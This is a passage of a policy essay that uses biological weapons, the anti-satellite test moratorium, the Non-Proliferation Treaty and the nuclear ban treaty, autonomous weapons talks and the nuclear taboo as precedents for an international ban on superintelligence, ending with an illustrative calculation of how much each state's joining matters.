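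Historians disagree about how much damage the false messages did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas published a history of the Soviet programme in 2012. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the book more cautiously, saying that the campaign may have reinforced an existing belief. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. These claims can all be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat might still have made more anthrax because it thought the Americans were doing so.

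In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its laboratories, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992 under American pressure and promised to close it.

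Russia agreed that year to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but it dragged out the negotiations until they ended in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Since 2021 the US State Department has said outright that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### How much the example achieved

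On an optimistic reading of this history, a powerful country set an example and nearly every other country followed. The membership figures and governments' public statements support this reading. No state now says that it has biological weapons or claims a right to them. The Soviet Union hid its programme for two decades rather than defending it as a necessity. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test of official justifications, the norm against biological weapons is very strong.

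Part of that norm is older than Nixon's decision, however. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of bacteriological weapons in 1925. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country was "fully prepared" to answer a germ attack in kind. According to Zilinskas, the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion, because it wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons. Governments were thus already embarrassed about possessing them thirty years before the American renunciation. The renunciation and the convention added a legal ban on possession.

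It is also hard to find a country that wanted biological weapons and gave them up because the United States had done so. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention never had a programme. South Africa ran a secret programme after joining, and Iraq built its arsenal after signing the convention but before ratifying it.

The American decision may still have kept some countries from starting programmes, though nobody can count how many. Some indirect evidence for this comes from what the Soviet Union learned from American research. Leitenberg found that virtually every line of work in the post-1972 Soviet programme followed something already visible in the American one, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets. A leading country that keeps developing a weapon shows others how to build it and gives them a reason to try. By ending its own work,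 the United States at least stopped adding to what others could copy.

The pessimistic reading, that the United States gave up something it hardly valued and its main rival cheated, better fits relations between the superpowers. Twenty years of undetected Soviet violations did the United States little harm because it did not depend on the weapon it had given up or on the Soviet Union keeping its promise. Soviet sprayers and bomblets could have reached Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the American mainland, and American nuclear weapons deterred their use.

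### The promise not to destroy satellites

Four countries have destroyed satellites of their own with missiles fired from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. These missiles are called direct-ascent anti-satellite weapons because they fly straight up at the target without first going into orbit. The United States did so in 1985 and again in 2008, when it said it was protecting people from the toxic fuel on board. China did so in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021.

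These collisions leave debris that can hit anyone's satellites, including those of the country that fired the missile. The Chinese test produced more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track. According to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later.

On April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. It was the first country to make this promise. No international law prohibited such tests, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. The promise is political, so a later president could withdraw it, as happened with the American limits on landmines.

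The promise is also narrow. The United States may still develop and keep anti-satellite missiles, test them without hitting a satellite, and use them in a war. The promise doesn't cover weapons that approach their targets in orbit, lasers, cyberattacks or the jamming of signals. The missile that destroyed the American satellite in 2008 was a modified missile-defence interceptor, and the navy can still test those interceptors against ballistic missiles.

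The United States therefore gave up almost nothing through its restraint. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) reported the foundation's statement that the announcement made explicit what had been implicit American policy since 2008. The Defense Department strongly supported the announcement. Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests bring little military advantage.

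The United States also had the most to gain from an end to such tests. RNT Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026) notes that the country has by far the most satellites and depends on them most. American businesses had an interest too. In November 2023, Axiom Space and Planet were among the signatories of a statement against destructive tests (Space.com, *26 aerospace companies sign statement against destructive anti-satellite tests*).

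Compliance is unusually easy to check. A missile that breaks up a satellite leaves hundreds or thousands of fragments, which radars in several countries can detect without the launching government's permission. After Russia's 2021 test, the crew of the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules, and Russia confirmed the test the next day.

This is partly because of how American diplomats chose to define the problem. Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how the United States and its allies stopped arguing about which objects in space counted as weapons and began to discuss which behaviour was responsible. Many satellites could serve as weapons, and an observer can't easily tell what their owners intend, but anyone with a good radar can see when a satellite has been destroyed.

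### Who followed, and who didn't

Canada made the same promise in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Germany and Japan in September, and Britain and South Korea in October. Switzerland, Australia and France did so before the end of the year, and the rest of the European Union followed in 2023. By about 2025, Secure World Foundation counted 37 countries besides the United States that had made it.

On December 7, 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, for an American-led resolution that called on all states to make the commitment. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. They were the only other countries that had destroyed satellites, and none of them has made the commitment since.

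China and Russia objected that the resolution did nothing about developing, deploying or using anti-satellite weapons. China added that the United States had already done the tests it needed and was giving up nothing. Both preferred their own draft treaty, first proposed in 2008, which would ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against satellites. The United States had opposed that draft, partly because it would have left ground-based missiles like China's untouched. India said it wanted a legally binding agreement. Each government had self-interested reasons for its position, but China's complaint about American tests was accurate.

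Some Indian strategists had wanted their country to test before any ban. They remembered that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised only states that had tested by 1967 as nuclear powers, which left India out. Countries may hurry to test if they expect early movers to write rules that protect states that have already tested. India tested three years before the American announcement, so the announcement can't have caused the test, but a campaign to ban any powerful technology could lead countries to hurry in this way.

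The number of countries making the promise has hardly grown since 2023. It stands at 38, about a fifth of the world's states, and the United States is the only one of them that had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. Well over a hundred governments voted for the resolution without making the promise, even though most of them have no such missiles and would give up nothing. Evidently, giving up little isn't enough reason for states to adopt a norm. Many may have seen no point in renouncing something they couldn't do, or may have preferred a treaty. The jump in 2023 came mostly from members of the European Union, which often act together.

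No country appears to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did in 2021, but that is too short a time to show that the promise has worked. There were four such events between 2007 and 2021, and eleven years passed between the second and the third even though no country had promised anything. If these events happened at random at that rate, four years would pass without one about a third of the time.

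Meanwhile, countries are competing in ways the promise doesn't cover. Erwin's *Space security moves to forefront as threats to satellites spread* (2026) reports that more of them are fielding technology to disrupt, degrade or disable satellites. In conflicts, they have mainly used methods that leave no wreckage, such as jamming and cyberattacks, according to New Space Economy's *Global Counterspace Capabilities 2026 and the Shift Toward Everyday Space Conflict* (2026). Both describe the Secure World Foundation's latest annual survey.

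### If the leader thinks the technology is decisive

The United States did not believe in either case that it was giving up a decisive advantage. In the cost formula, c was close to zero, or smaller than the country's own gain from restraint. The two cases therefore can't show that a government would be the first to stop building superintelligence if it thought the technology would determine who dominates the world. The nearest thing to evidence is Nixon's chemical arsenal. It mattered far less than superintelligence might, yet the United States kept it until a treaty bound its rivals and provided for inspections.

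The cases are more informative about how a rival might respond if the leader did stop. The United States had ended its offensive programme and invited observers, but Soviet officials who wanted money for their own programme could still claim that the American one was continuing in secret. A similar claim about AI would be easier to make. Soviet officials had to allege that American weapons work had moved into companies and universities, whereas private companies already do most of the leading work on AI. A model in training also looks much the same from outside whatever its purpose. An American government that paused would need to let Chinese experts see far more than Petrovsky saw in 1972. It would also have to make sure that its own intelligence agencies weren't telling Beijing something different.

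The satellite promise suggests that a ban should cover an act outsiders can see. Training an AI system leaves no debris, but very large data centres are hard to hide, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on keeping track of chips for a similar reason. As with the Hague ban on gas shells, though, governments can switch to methods the rule leaves out, such as jamming and lasers in space. The satellite norm is still useful despite this gap, because each avoided test means less debris, but a ban on superintelligence that left out one workable way of building it might achieve nothing.

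## When states without the weapon lead

The United States lost little by renouncing germ weapons and anti-satellite tests. Most governments would lose even less by banning superintelligence, because they have no prospect of building it.

States without a weapon have campaigned against it before. Ireland began a campaign in 1958 that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union joined. Later campaigns, for a complete ban on nuclear weapons and for a treaty on autonomous weapons, have won large majorities at the United Nations, but the main military powers have stayed away or blocked them.

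### Ireland's resolutions

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and France was close to testing one. Ireland had no nuclear industry and belonged to no military alliance. Its minister for external affairs, Frank Aiken, had annoyed Washington the year before by proposing that foreign troops pull back from central Europe. In the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll describes how Aiken then narrowed his aim. Disarmament talks were deadlocked, so he suggested that governments first stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries.

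In October 1958 Aiken proposed an exchange of promises. Countries with nuclear weapons would stop supplying them to others, and countries without them would not develop any. Both promises would be voluntary and last only as long as a suspension of nuclear tests. Even so, the US State Department called the idea "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to declassified papers described in the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*.

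NATO was the main difficulty. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and its rockets would soon be able to reach American cities. European governments wondered whether the United States would still risk those cities to defend Europe. The United States wanted to reassure its allies by sharing nuclear weapons with them, which a rule against transferring the weapons might have prevented. Aiken withdrew his draft and asked only for a vote on a paragraph saying that more nuclear powers would endanger peace. It passed 37 to 0, but 44 states abstained, including those aligned with the West.

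Aiken tried again every year. The General Assembly passed his first full resolution in 1959 and a second in 1960. The third and most ambitious became possible only after John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, because he was willing to override the objections of several NATO allies. Irish diplomats helped by leaving nuclear sharing out of the text, and the assembly adopted the resolution on December 4, 1961. In The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*, a junior member of the Irish delegation recalls the decision as unanimous, which at the United Nations means that no delegation had reservations. France may have had some, however, because according to O'Driscoll the Irish used adoption by acclamation to get round French objections.

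Aiken also had critics at home, where opposition politicians complained that "a tiny country" with no nuclear ambitions should leave such matters to the great powers and stop offending its friends. A government that bans superintelligence without being able to build it can expect the same complaint. But Ireland's lack of a stake was part of Aiken's appeal. Soviet bloc governments thought he sincerely wanted to reduce tension, even though he was an anti-communist, and Ireland's anti-colonial history won it admirers in Africa and Asia.

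### Why the superpowers agreed

The 1961 resolution called for a treaty, which took almost seven more years. A disarmament committee in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, did most of the work. Moscow would not accept any arrangement that gave West Germany a share in the control of nuclear weapons, and until the mid-1960s Washington was still considering a nuclear-armed fleet with crews from several NATO countries. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, reminded both superpowers that other countries would follow. The treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and Aiken was the first minister to sign it in Moscow. It recognised five nuclear powers and required all other members to go without nuclear weapons.

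Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the superpowers colluded to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. Both superpowers had seen new nuclear powers disrupt their alliances, as France grew more independent of NATO and China broke with Moscow. Working together let them share the burden of stopping others, and neither had to worry that its rival would take advantage of its efforts. The historian Leopoldo Nuti objects in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) that this account leaves out much of the Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and thinks the Soviet arsenal's growth to rough equality with the American one forced both sides to look for stability.

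On either account the superpowers supported the treaty because it served their interests, and Aiken would have agreed. He believed that only they could create a worldwide agreement and that both would gain from one. By 1968 he opposed delaying the treaty over finer points, because he thought the superpowers' willingness mattered most. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 policy brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, describes the result as a system that has safeguarded the superpowers' dominance for decades.

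Ireland still contributed to the treaty. The exchange of promises that Aiken proposed in 1958 became its core, and he put it on the agenda while Washington was hostile to the idea. A rule that reserves nuclear weapons for a few countries was probably also more persuasive coming from a neutral country that had none. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, coercing a few reluctant states was practical for the superpowers only if most others complied voluntarily.

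But it's hard to argue that pressure from small states changed what the superpowers wanted. Aiken already had majorities in the General Assembly in 1959 and 1960, and he got the stronger resolution only after a new American president took office.

### What the other states received

Countries without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for staying that way. American documents in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) show that these countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". To win them over, the superpowers supported proposals from Mexico. In *Report of the Representative of Mexico* (1968), García Robles told his government that Latin American countries had also suggested changes to the text and that the superpowers had accepted some. The final treaty promised members access to civilian nuclear technology, and its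 Article VI required all members, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Some states needed more than the treaty offered. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the treaty as a contract in which the nuclear powers buy other countries' restraint. In his model, a state gives up the bomb if

payment for joining + penalty for staying out ≥ value of the bomb against a local rival − cost of building it

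A treaty offers everyone the same terms, which saves negotiating with each country separately. But terms generous enough for the most reluctant state would be far too generous for the rest. Verdier concludes that the nuclear powers did best to set terms that satisfied states with little to lose and to make private deals with states that had somewhat more to lose. The nuclear powers left out the few states that demanded too much and punished some of them.

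Mexico, Peru and Senegal were among the countries that quickly joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without further inducements. Most NATO members already had American nuclear protection. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for a bomb, but it dropped the purchase after the United States threatened to cut off supplies for a reactor under construction there and promised to keep American forces in the country. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in the 1990s after American mediation and financial help. Ukraine also received security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum, which Russia later broke. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

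Verdier assumes payoffs that make the condition for giving up the bomb the same whether or not a state's rival has given it up, which is hard to believe. His own example of Sweden suggests otherwise. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that his country could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly and had no desire to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got them. For Sweden, other countries' restraint was a large part of the reward for abstaining. Coe and Vaynman likewise think that states are much more willing to abstain if they expect the great powers to keep their neighbours from getting the bomb. In the threshold formula, this is the case where k is negative and each abstention makes the next one easier. The superpowers could create that expectation with inspections and threats, which Ireland could never have done.

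More than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't account for every country that stopped, but it probably helped a good deal. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* show that American officials warned early on that a member could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and quickly build a bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

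### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The nuclear powers never delivered the disarmament they had promised to negotiate. Verdier notes that this has caused trouble at every review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia blocked agreement at the 2022 conference, and disputes stymied the next one too, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Many non-nuclear states had already decided to go ahead by themselves. On July 7, 2017, they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. It forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

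All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and none has joined the resulting treaty. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it cast the only vote against adopting it.

The ban treaty had 75 members by November 2026, and another 26 states had signed without ratifying, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Nearly two fifths of the world's states have therefore fully adopted the norm, more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink thought necessary for tipping. Yet adoption has slowed. The treaty gained its first fifty ratifications in just over three years and another fifteen by June 2022, when it reached about a third of all states. It has gained only ten more in the four years and more since then. In a cascade, adoption would have sped up after reaching a third. This looks much more like Granovetter's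 model of a crowd that settles at an equilibrium once everyone with a low threshold has joined.

The new treaty added very little to the obligations of its members, almost all of whom had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons. Even so, 47 fewer states have joined than voted for the text. Some parliaments are slow, and some governments have an ally to consider. Sweden voted for the treaty but decided in 2019 not to sign it.

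There is little evidence that the ban has changed the behaviour of nuclear-armed states or their allies. Its supporters hoped to make nuclear weapons harder to finance. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies that make them. Campaigners credit the treaty for this decision, though the fund cited changes in society more generally. Governments pay for most nuclear weapons work in any case, and the Quincy Institute estimates that the planned modernisation of the American arsenal will cost about $1.7 trillion over thirty years.

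The effect on alliances seemed more promising at first. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2022, which suggested that some NATO governments felt they had to engage with it. Germany and Norway then stayed away from the third meeting in March 2025, as European governments were looking for more nuclear protection against Russia.

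South Africa presided over the treaty's first review conference, which opened in New York on November 30, 2026, and was due to end on December 4 with an action plan for the next five years. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told reporters that no other country had developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). This gives South Africa a moral standing that few members have, but it dismantled its bombs around 1990, long before the treaty existed. The last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. The president of the General Assembly told the conference that the world had more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and would probably have more in future.

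### Whether such treaties constrain the holdouts

In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower makes the best case for treaties of this kind. He rejects the assumption that international rules depend on powerful states to develop and enforce them. He argues that a treaty belongs to a wider social system in which law helps define acceptable behaviour, so it creates expectations even for governments that refuse to join. Those governments have to explain themselves, and by arguing about the rule they acknowledge its importance. Over time they may change their behaviour.

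Bower's main example is the landmine ban. He found widespread changes in behaviour among its members and among military powers outside it, including the United States. Some of these holdouts also came to accept a complete ban as a future goal. His 2017 book also covers the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes individuals for genocide and war crimes. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, he concludes that going ahead without the great powers did not on balance harm either cause.

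Sceptics reply that great powers comply with such treaties only when they give up little by doing so. Realist scholars such as John Mearsheimer hold that international institutions merely reflect the calculations of powerful states. On this view, the United States avoided landmines only while it had little need of them, and the recent reversals in its policy support this view. Bower could fairly answer that a norm which influenced a superpower for two decades did a lot of good, even if the influence didn't last.

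The landmine case can't settle this argument, because complying with the norm was mostly in states' own interest. Bower's comparison with the International Criminal Court is more useful, as he found that the court had changed the conduct of outsiders less than the landmine ban had. Joining the court challenges a state's sovereignty more fundamentally than giving up mines does. The court also relies more on the resources of powerful states, so they can obstruct it more easily. Two cases are very few, but the treaty that required the greater sacrifice had less influence on holdouts, as the sceptics would expect. A ban on superintelligence would have both of the court's disadvantages, because it would require states to give up a lot and would need the great powers to monitor chips and data centres.

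The nuclear ban fits this pattern. The United States took the treaty seriously. In 2016 it urged its NATO allies to vote against starting negotiations, and in October 2020, shortly before the fiftieth ratification, it wrote to countries that had joined and asked them to withdraw. Governments don't usually lobby against treaties they consider meaningless, so Bower is right that holdouts can't ignore the norm. But the United States was mainly trying to protect its alliances, and it did not reduce its reliance on nuclear weapons.

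### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets using sensor data, without a person choosing them. Campaigners formed the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots in the early 2010s, hoping to ban such weapons before armies depended on them. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that decides by consensus and that banned blinding lasers but failed to ban landmines.

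The campaign has broad support. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four, with eleven abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. A second resolution got 166 votes a year later. In November 2025 a third passed the assembly's disarmament committee by 156 votes to five, but this time the United States joined Russia in opposing it. As with the landmine resolutions, most governments could vote yes without giving up any weapon they expected to have.

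Support on this scale counts for little in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on states that exploited this rule. There was some progress on September 4, 2026, when a group of government experts adopted by consensus a final report listing elements for a possible agreement. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) explained that the group reached consensus partly by leaving open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

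The convention's 128 members met from November 16 to 20 to decide what to do with the report. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the members could not agree on a mandate for a binding ban and reached only a minimal consensus.

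The United States had meanwhile promoted its own norm through the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, though not Russia or China. Endorsing governments say they will use military AI in line with international law, test it properly, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that misbehave. The declaration is not legally binding and prohibits no weapon. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out. A careful army would want to do most of the rest anyway, so while the declaration may improve how armed forces handle AI, it doesn't show that they would give up a useful weapon.

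Delay has made a ban on autonomous weapons harder to get. When the Geneva talks began, these weapons were mostly a prospect, as blinding lasers were in 1995. By November 2026, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International was citing a growing number of reports that armies were already testing and deploying them. A government that would once have given up a research programme would now have to give up weapons its soldiers use or expect to face. A ban on superintelligence could become harder to get in much the same way, since AI companies and armies are likely to depend more on each new generation of models.

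Campaigners could still take the issue out of Geneva, as they did with landmines, or the General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did with the nuclear ban. Either route could produce a strong treaty within a few years. But great-power opposition helped the landmine campaign because Canada and other middle powers could lead and still protect their own people from mines. A country that gave up autonomous weapons would still face those of its enemies.

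### Who has to give something up

The superpowers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the main military powers have refused the two later proposals. The number of supporting states does not explain the difference, since only 37 supported Aiken in his first vote, while 166 voted for the second resolution on autonomous weapons. The voting rules do not explain it either. Campaigners against nuclear weapons used majority votes and campaigners against autonomous weapons have so far worked mainly by consensus, but neither group persuaded the leading powers to join.

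The treaties differ mainly in who has to give something up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their arsenals and barred other countries from acquiring their own. The United States abandoned the plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, but it got something it valued more in return. The superpowers could also reward countries that joined and threaten those that didn't. The nuclear ban would require the nuclear powers to surrender weapons they consider essential, and its supporters have little to offer them except approval. The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons is less demanding, but it too would restrict the strongest armies most, and its supporters are no better able to compensate them.

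Governments that wanted to do for superintelligence what Ireland did for nuclear weapons could propose a treaty that let the United States and China develop it and barred everyone else. Both countries might well accept. But if superintelligence would destroy everyone, including whoever built it, a treaty that let two countries keep building it would not prevent the disaster. A ban on all states would require the two leading countries to give up much more than the superpowers did in 1968, unless they had already concluded that winning the race was worthless.

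If they did reach that conclusion, small states could be more useful. They could have a text ready, as Aiken did when Kennedy took office, and they could accept the ban themselves, which would leave the United States and China with fewer countries to police.

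## Why a ban on building depends on a few states

A norm can forbid states to use a weapon or to possess it. The treaty banning nuclear weapons forbids both, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even against enemies that could not have retaliated with one. Governments could refrain from using nuclear weapons and still keep their arsenals, but the treaty would require them to give those arsenals up. A prohibition on superintelligence would also forbid possession, so the long record of states not using nuclear weapons is a weaker precedent for it than it first appears.

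### The nuclear taboo

Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, pointed out that several cases of nuclear restraint are not explained by deterrence, the fear of retaliation that most people credit for the absence of nuclear war. The United States did not use the bomb again in the ten years or so after 1945, when it had first a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage, or later in Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Weaker countries may even have counted on this restraint. Argentina had no nuclear weapons when it went to war with nuclear-armed Britain in 1982.

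Tannenwald attributes part of the restraint to a norm, which she calls a taboo because political and military leaders often used the word. She doesn't claim that it explains most cases of non-use. She argues that the taboo made nuclear use less likely by separating nuclear weapons from "conventional" ones and by making restraint part of being a civilised state. A leader who wanted to use nuclear weapons would have to justify the decision in many forums. Peace movements did much to build the norm, and American governments resisted it for decades.

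The taboo applies to using nuclear weapons first. Governments still relied on the weapons to deter enemies, make threats and reassure allies, and as Tannenwald noted in her later book, arsenals grew larger and deadlier during most of the Cold War. A nuclear power that followed the taboo gave up an option in wars it could survive losing, but it kept its weapons to retaliate if another state broke the taboo and to use in a war that threatened its survival.

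### How firmly Americans hold it

Even this less demanding norm may be weaker than it looks. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strongly the American public holds it in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). People read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory, and the president could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional missiles had only a 45 per cent chance, about half did. The researchers concluded that the public has a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and mostly cares how useful they would be.

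Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then recreated President Truman's 1945 choice. In July 2015, they showed a representative sample of Americans a story in which Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. According to War on the Rocks, the fighting in the story had already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could order an invasion that would probably kill another 20,000, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. Depending on the version, the air strike would kill 100,000 civilians with conventional weapons, or either 100,000 or 2 million with a nuclear weapon.

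Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reported that 60 per cent of respondents would have approved of killing the 2 million. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reported that 67 per cent preferred the conventional strike to an invasion. In a separate poll that year, only 46 per cent of Americans said that bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been right, down from 85 per cent in 1945. But respondents to that poll weren't asked to weigh Japanese lives against those of American soldiers.

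Other researchers think the scenario produces much of this result. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key question with variations. They found that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong, and the researchers expect a majority would oppose it in a real case. Respondents asked first to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve of the strike, according to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches. *Breaking Bad* develops the criticism that survey experiments can prime Americans to accept war crimes. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and leave out political stakes, so they built their own experiment around Donald Trump's remarks on nuclear weapons in the 2016 campaign.

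People's answers also depend on the options they are given. The Journalist's Resource noted that when Sagan and Valentino added a diplomatic settlement that would have removed Iran's supreme leader from power without prosecuting him, about as many people chose it as chose the nuclear strike that killed 100,000. The latest experiments with the Iran story, reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), found no general human attitude to using nuclear weapons, because answers depended heavily on the context and the person.

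Some people support nuclear use even by a country other than their own. In experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents favoured it. None of the targets in those scenarios had nuclear weapons, however, so respondents had no retaliation to fear.

Presidents decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and nobody can survey them as they decide. Tannenwald's evidence comes from decisions in real wars, and governments in real crises were also tempted to use the weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024), which criticises the theory behind the survey research, notes that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered ending the Korean War with atomic weapons. The surveys are most useful for showing that Americans' support for the norm fell as researchers raised the gain from breaking it. A government that expected superintelligence to decide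 who dominates the world would be weighing a far larger gain than a quicker end to one war.

### Nothing in reserve

A state that keeps its promise not to build superintelligence will have none of its own to respond with if a rival secretly builds one and keeps it under control. If the state has nuclear weapons, they might still deter an invasion, at least until the rival's AI found a way to disable them. States without nuclear weapons would not have even that protection.

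Governments could keep enough chips and researchers in reserve to restart work quickly. This would make a ban easier to sign, since no member would be helpless if another cheated, but it would also shorten the time a cheat needed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues takes the opposite approach. MIRI, their institute, explains that a state leaving the agreement would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its chip clusters and its other means of building superintelligence. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it would still be exposed to sanctions and sabotage. These terms are probably necessary for an effective ban, but they would leave each member without a reserve to fall back on if another cheated.

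There is little historical evidence that great powers accept such terms. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The American decision on germ weapons fits this pattern, because nuclear weapons could do the same job. They see a strong precedent for only one multilateral arrangement, which combines non-proliferation with norms about use, as states have done with nuclear weapons. They also note that the great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those international nuclear inspectors carry out in smaller countries.

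Few technologies have been powerful enough to test the claim, so the lack of a precedent isn't strong evidence that a ban is impossible. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves think it is too soon to say which arrangement is most feasible for AI. They also revive an idea from the early nuclear age, an international monopoly on the technology. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a ban, but states would give up some sovereignty. It also would not satisfy anyone who thinks superintelligence would destroy whoever built it.

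### One builder is enough

Each country that stops laying landmines makes some people safer, but a ban on superintelligence does almost no good if one state outside it builds the technology, at least if the campaigners are right about the danger. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett describes a similar problem in the eradication of smallpox. The disease could spread again from any country that still had it, so everybody's safety depended on the last country to get rid of it, which was Somalia in 1977. But Somalia wanted to be rid of smallpox too, whereas the last state still working on superintelligence might expect to gain more than anyone else.

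A simple calculation makes clear why the number of adopters is such a poor measure of success here. If p is the chance that a given state builds superintelligence during some period, and each state's chance is independent of the others', then

chance that nobody builds = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose that two leading states each have a 50 per cent chance of building it, eight others have a 1 per cent chance each, and the rest have none. These numbers are invented. If joining a ban reduces a state's chance to zero, the results are as follows:

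| States that join the ban | Chance that nobody builds |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| The eight others | 25% |
| One leader | 46% |
| Both leaders | 92% |

Eight new members improve the odds by about two percentage points, while one leader improves them by twenty-three. If all the remaining states joined too, the odds wouldn't change, because those states were never going to build the technology. In the threshold model, the same states could produce a typical norm cascade.

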